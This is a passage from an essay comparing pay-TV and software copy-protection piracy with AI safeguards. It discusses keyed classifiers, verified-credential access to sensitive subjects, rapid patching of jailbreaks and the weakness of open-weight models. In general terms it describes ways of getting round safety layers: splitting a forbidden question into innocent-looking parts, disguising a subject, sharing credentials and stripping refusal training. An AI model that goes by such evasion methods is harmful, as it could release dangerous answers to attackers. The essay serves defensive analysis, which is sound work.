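Ross Anderson, who wrote *Copyright and DRM*, worked on another version, described in *The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a network to keep its activations within chosen ranges when it processed ordinary images, and an image that pushed them outside those ranges set off an alarm. A manufacturer could choose different ranges for each product, so the ranges worked like a key. On a small network for reading handwritten digits, the method detected 99% of the images from a simple attack but only 14% of those from a strong one. The researchers intended it to stop attacks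 that take little computation, while using little itself.

*Sitatapatra* (2019) also put keys into image-recognition networks. An opponent who could observe a network's inputs and outputs could still find images that fooled it, but they did not work against a network with a different key. Sky would have benefited from a similar limit on how far a break could spread, because its cards all shared the same secrets.

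A provider could try something similar by using a differently trained classifier for each group of users, so a jailbreak that worked for one group might fail for another. The experiments on image recognition don't show whether this would work for language models. *Sitatapatra* also found it impractical to give every cheap mass-market device its own key, though that objection is weaker for software that runs on a provider's own computers.

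### Who is asking

A conditional access system determines who can watch, regardless of what the film contains. A safety layer usually has to assess the request itself, because it has little information about the person who sent it.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains why a safety layer that sees only the text of a request can't avoid mistakes. The same question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, and the safety layer has to treat both alike. Users can describe themselves in the prompt, but an attacker can lie.

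Wybitul proposes giving users credentials that an outside organisation has verified, such as proof that they work at a research institution. A classifier would sort the model's answers by subject, and the system would release answers about advanced virology, for example, only to people with the right credential. Users would need no credential for everyday questions, and the model would still refuse clearly harmful requests, even from people with credentials.

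The proposal would also help against attackers who split a forbidden question into innocent-looking technical ones. A classifier that detects harm has to let many of those through to avoid blocking students and researchers. Under the proposal, the classifier would instead detect advanced virology and could block all such questions until the user shows a credential.

A credential is much more like a key than a classifier's parameters are, because the company can cancel it and nobody can discover it by asking the model questions. Anthropic already does something similar by offering Mythos to approved organisations and Fable to everyone else.

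But credentials would bring back a pay-TV problem. An approved user could lend out a login or pass on the answers, much as the owner of a paid card could share its control words, though the provider might notice unusual use of the login. The classifier would also still have to recognise advanced virology, so an attacker without a credential could try to disguise the subject. Wybitul accepts that the system would raise privacy concerns and give some people less access than others.

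Verification would most help the honest users whom safety layers now inconvenience. Pay-TV subscribers had to install a new card every few years, whereas a programmer or biologist may run into a false positive several times a day. Testers have begun to measure these errors. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rates models on both how well they answer harmless requests and how reliably they refuse harmful ones, so a company should not be able to get a high score by making its model refuse everything.

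### When one answer is enough

Pay-TV pirates needed a working card every day because they were stealing a continuous broadcast. Black Sunday was a success for DirecTV even though pirates soon found a fix, because every evening without service made a hacked card less attractive. Sky could likewise make pirate cards a nuisance by disabling them every few weeks.

Cutting off access helps much less once the attacker has a dangerous answer. The provider can close the account and fix the safeguard, but the attacker keeps the text, and instructions for making a weapon may stay useful for decades.

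Peng and colleagues identify this as a limit of rapid repair. Rapid repair works best when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker must question the jailbroken model many times, which gives the provider time to step in. They warn that it may be inadequate if a single answer can directly cause serious harm. How well the pay-TV approach works for AI models therefore depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Constant interruption could stop an amateur who needs help with 50 steps of a project, but may come too late to stop an expert who is missing one fact.

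The two cases also differ in how much harm one attacker can do. A pirate who broke a card and told nobody got free television for one household. Specialists may have broken Sky's 11 and 12 cards in private, but Sky lost serious money only when thousands of people had pirate cards, and dealers could hardly sell that many in secret. With AI, a single person using a private jailbreak could do great harm, so keeping a break from spreading protects the public less than it protected Sky.

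Pay-TV operators could also tolerate a lot of piracy. Sky kept operating while losing about 5% of its revenue to pirate cards, and the European Broadcasting Union's engineers aimed only to make piracy unprofitable. That aim is reasonable for an AI company trying to prevent small frauds, but it is too low when the threat is a weapon that could kill thousands of people and the attacker may not be seeking a profit.

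Williams-King and colleagues argue that systems whose failure would be catastrophic need guarantees, preferably mathematical ones. They give the example of NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to keep it to 0.01 errors per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary professional software. Even NASA has lost missions to software errors, even though its engineers could write down what the software was supposed to do. Williams-King and colleagues concede that it is hard to state human intentions precisely enough to prove that an AI system will respect them.

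### Open weights, the card that nobody can swap

The provider loses most of its advantages when it releases a model's weights, so an open-weight model is much like a smart card that the operator can never replace.

The history of software copying may be an even closer match. In the 1980s, companies sold programs with built-in copy protection. *Copyright and DRM* describes how hobbyists removed the checks and competed to be the first to put an unprotected version online. Even people who had paid often preferred the unprotected copy because it was more reliable and easier to back up. Users of open-weight models share versions without refusal training for some of the same reasons, including to avoid refusals of harmless requests.

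The software industry learned that a copy-protection check would not last unless some essential part of the program was out of the customer's reach. Companies first put that part in a small device that plugged into the computer, then on a licence server, and eventually in the cloud. Once customers rented software over the internet, they could no longer keep an old version or use it offline, and copying largely stopped being an issue. Hosted AI models have had this protection from the start, and a developer gives it up by publishing the weights.

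Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data is a partial substitute. Users can't unlock knowledge that the model never had, though retraining can add it back. Smart cards had no equivalent, because a card without the keys would have been useless to paying subscribers too.

In one respect, broken protection is harder to recover from on an open-weight model than on a pay-TV card that nobody can swap. A pay-TV card needs a signal that the broadcaster controls. General Instrument didn't have to collect the altered VideoCipher II boxes, because they lost their value when the channels moved to a new system. An open-weight model needs nothing more from its developer, so old copies will keep working as long as someone has a computer that can run them.
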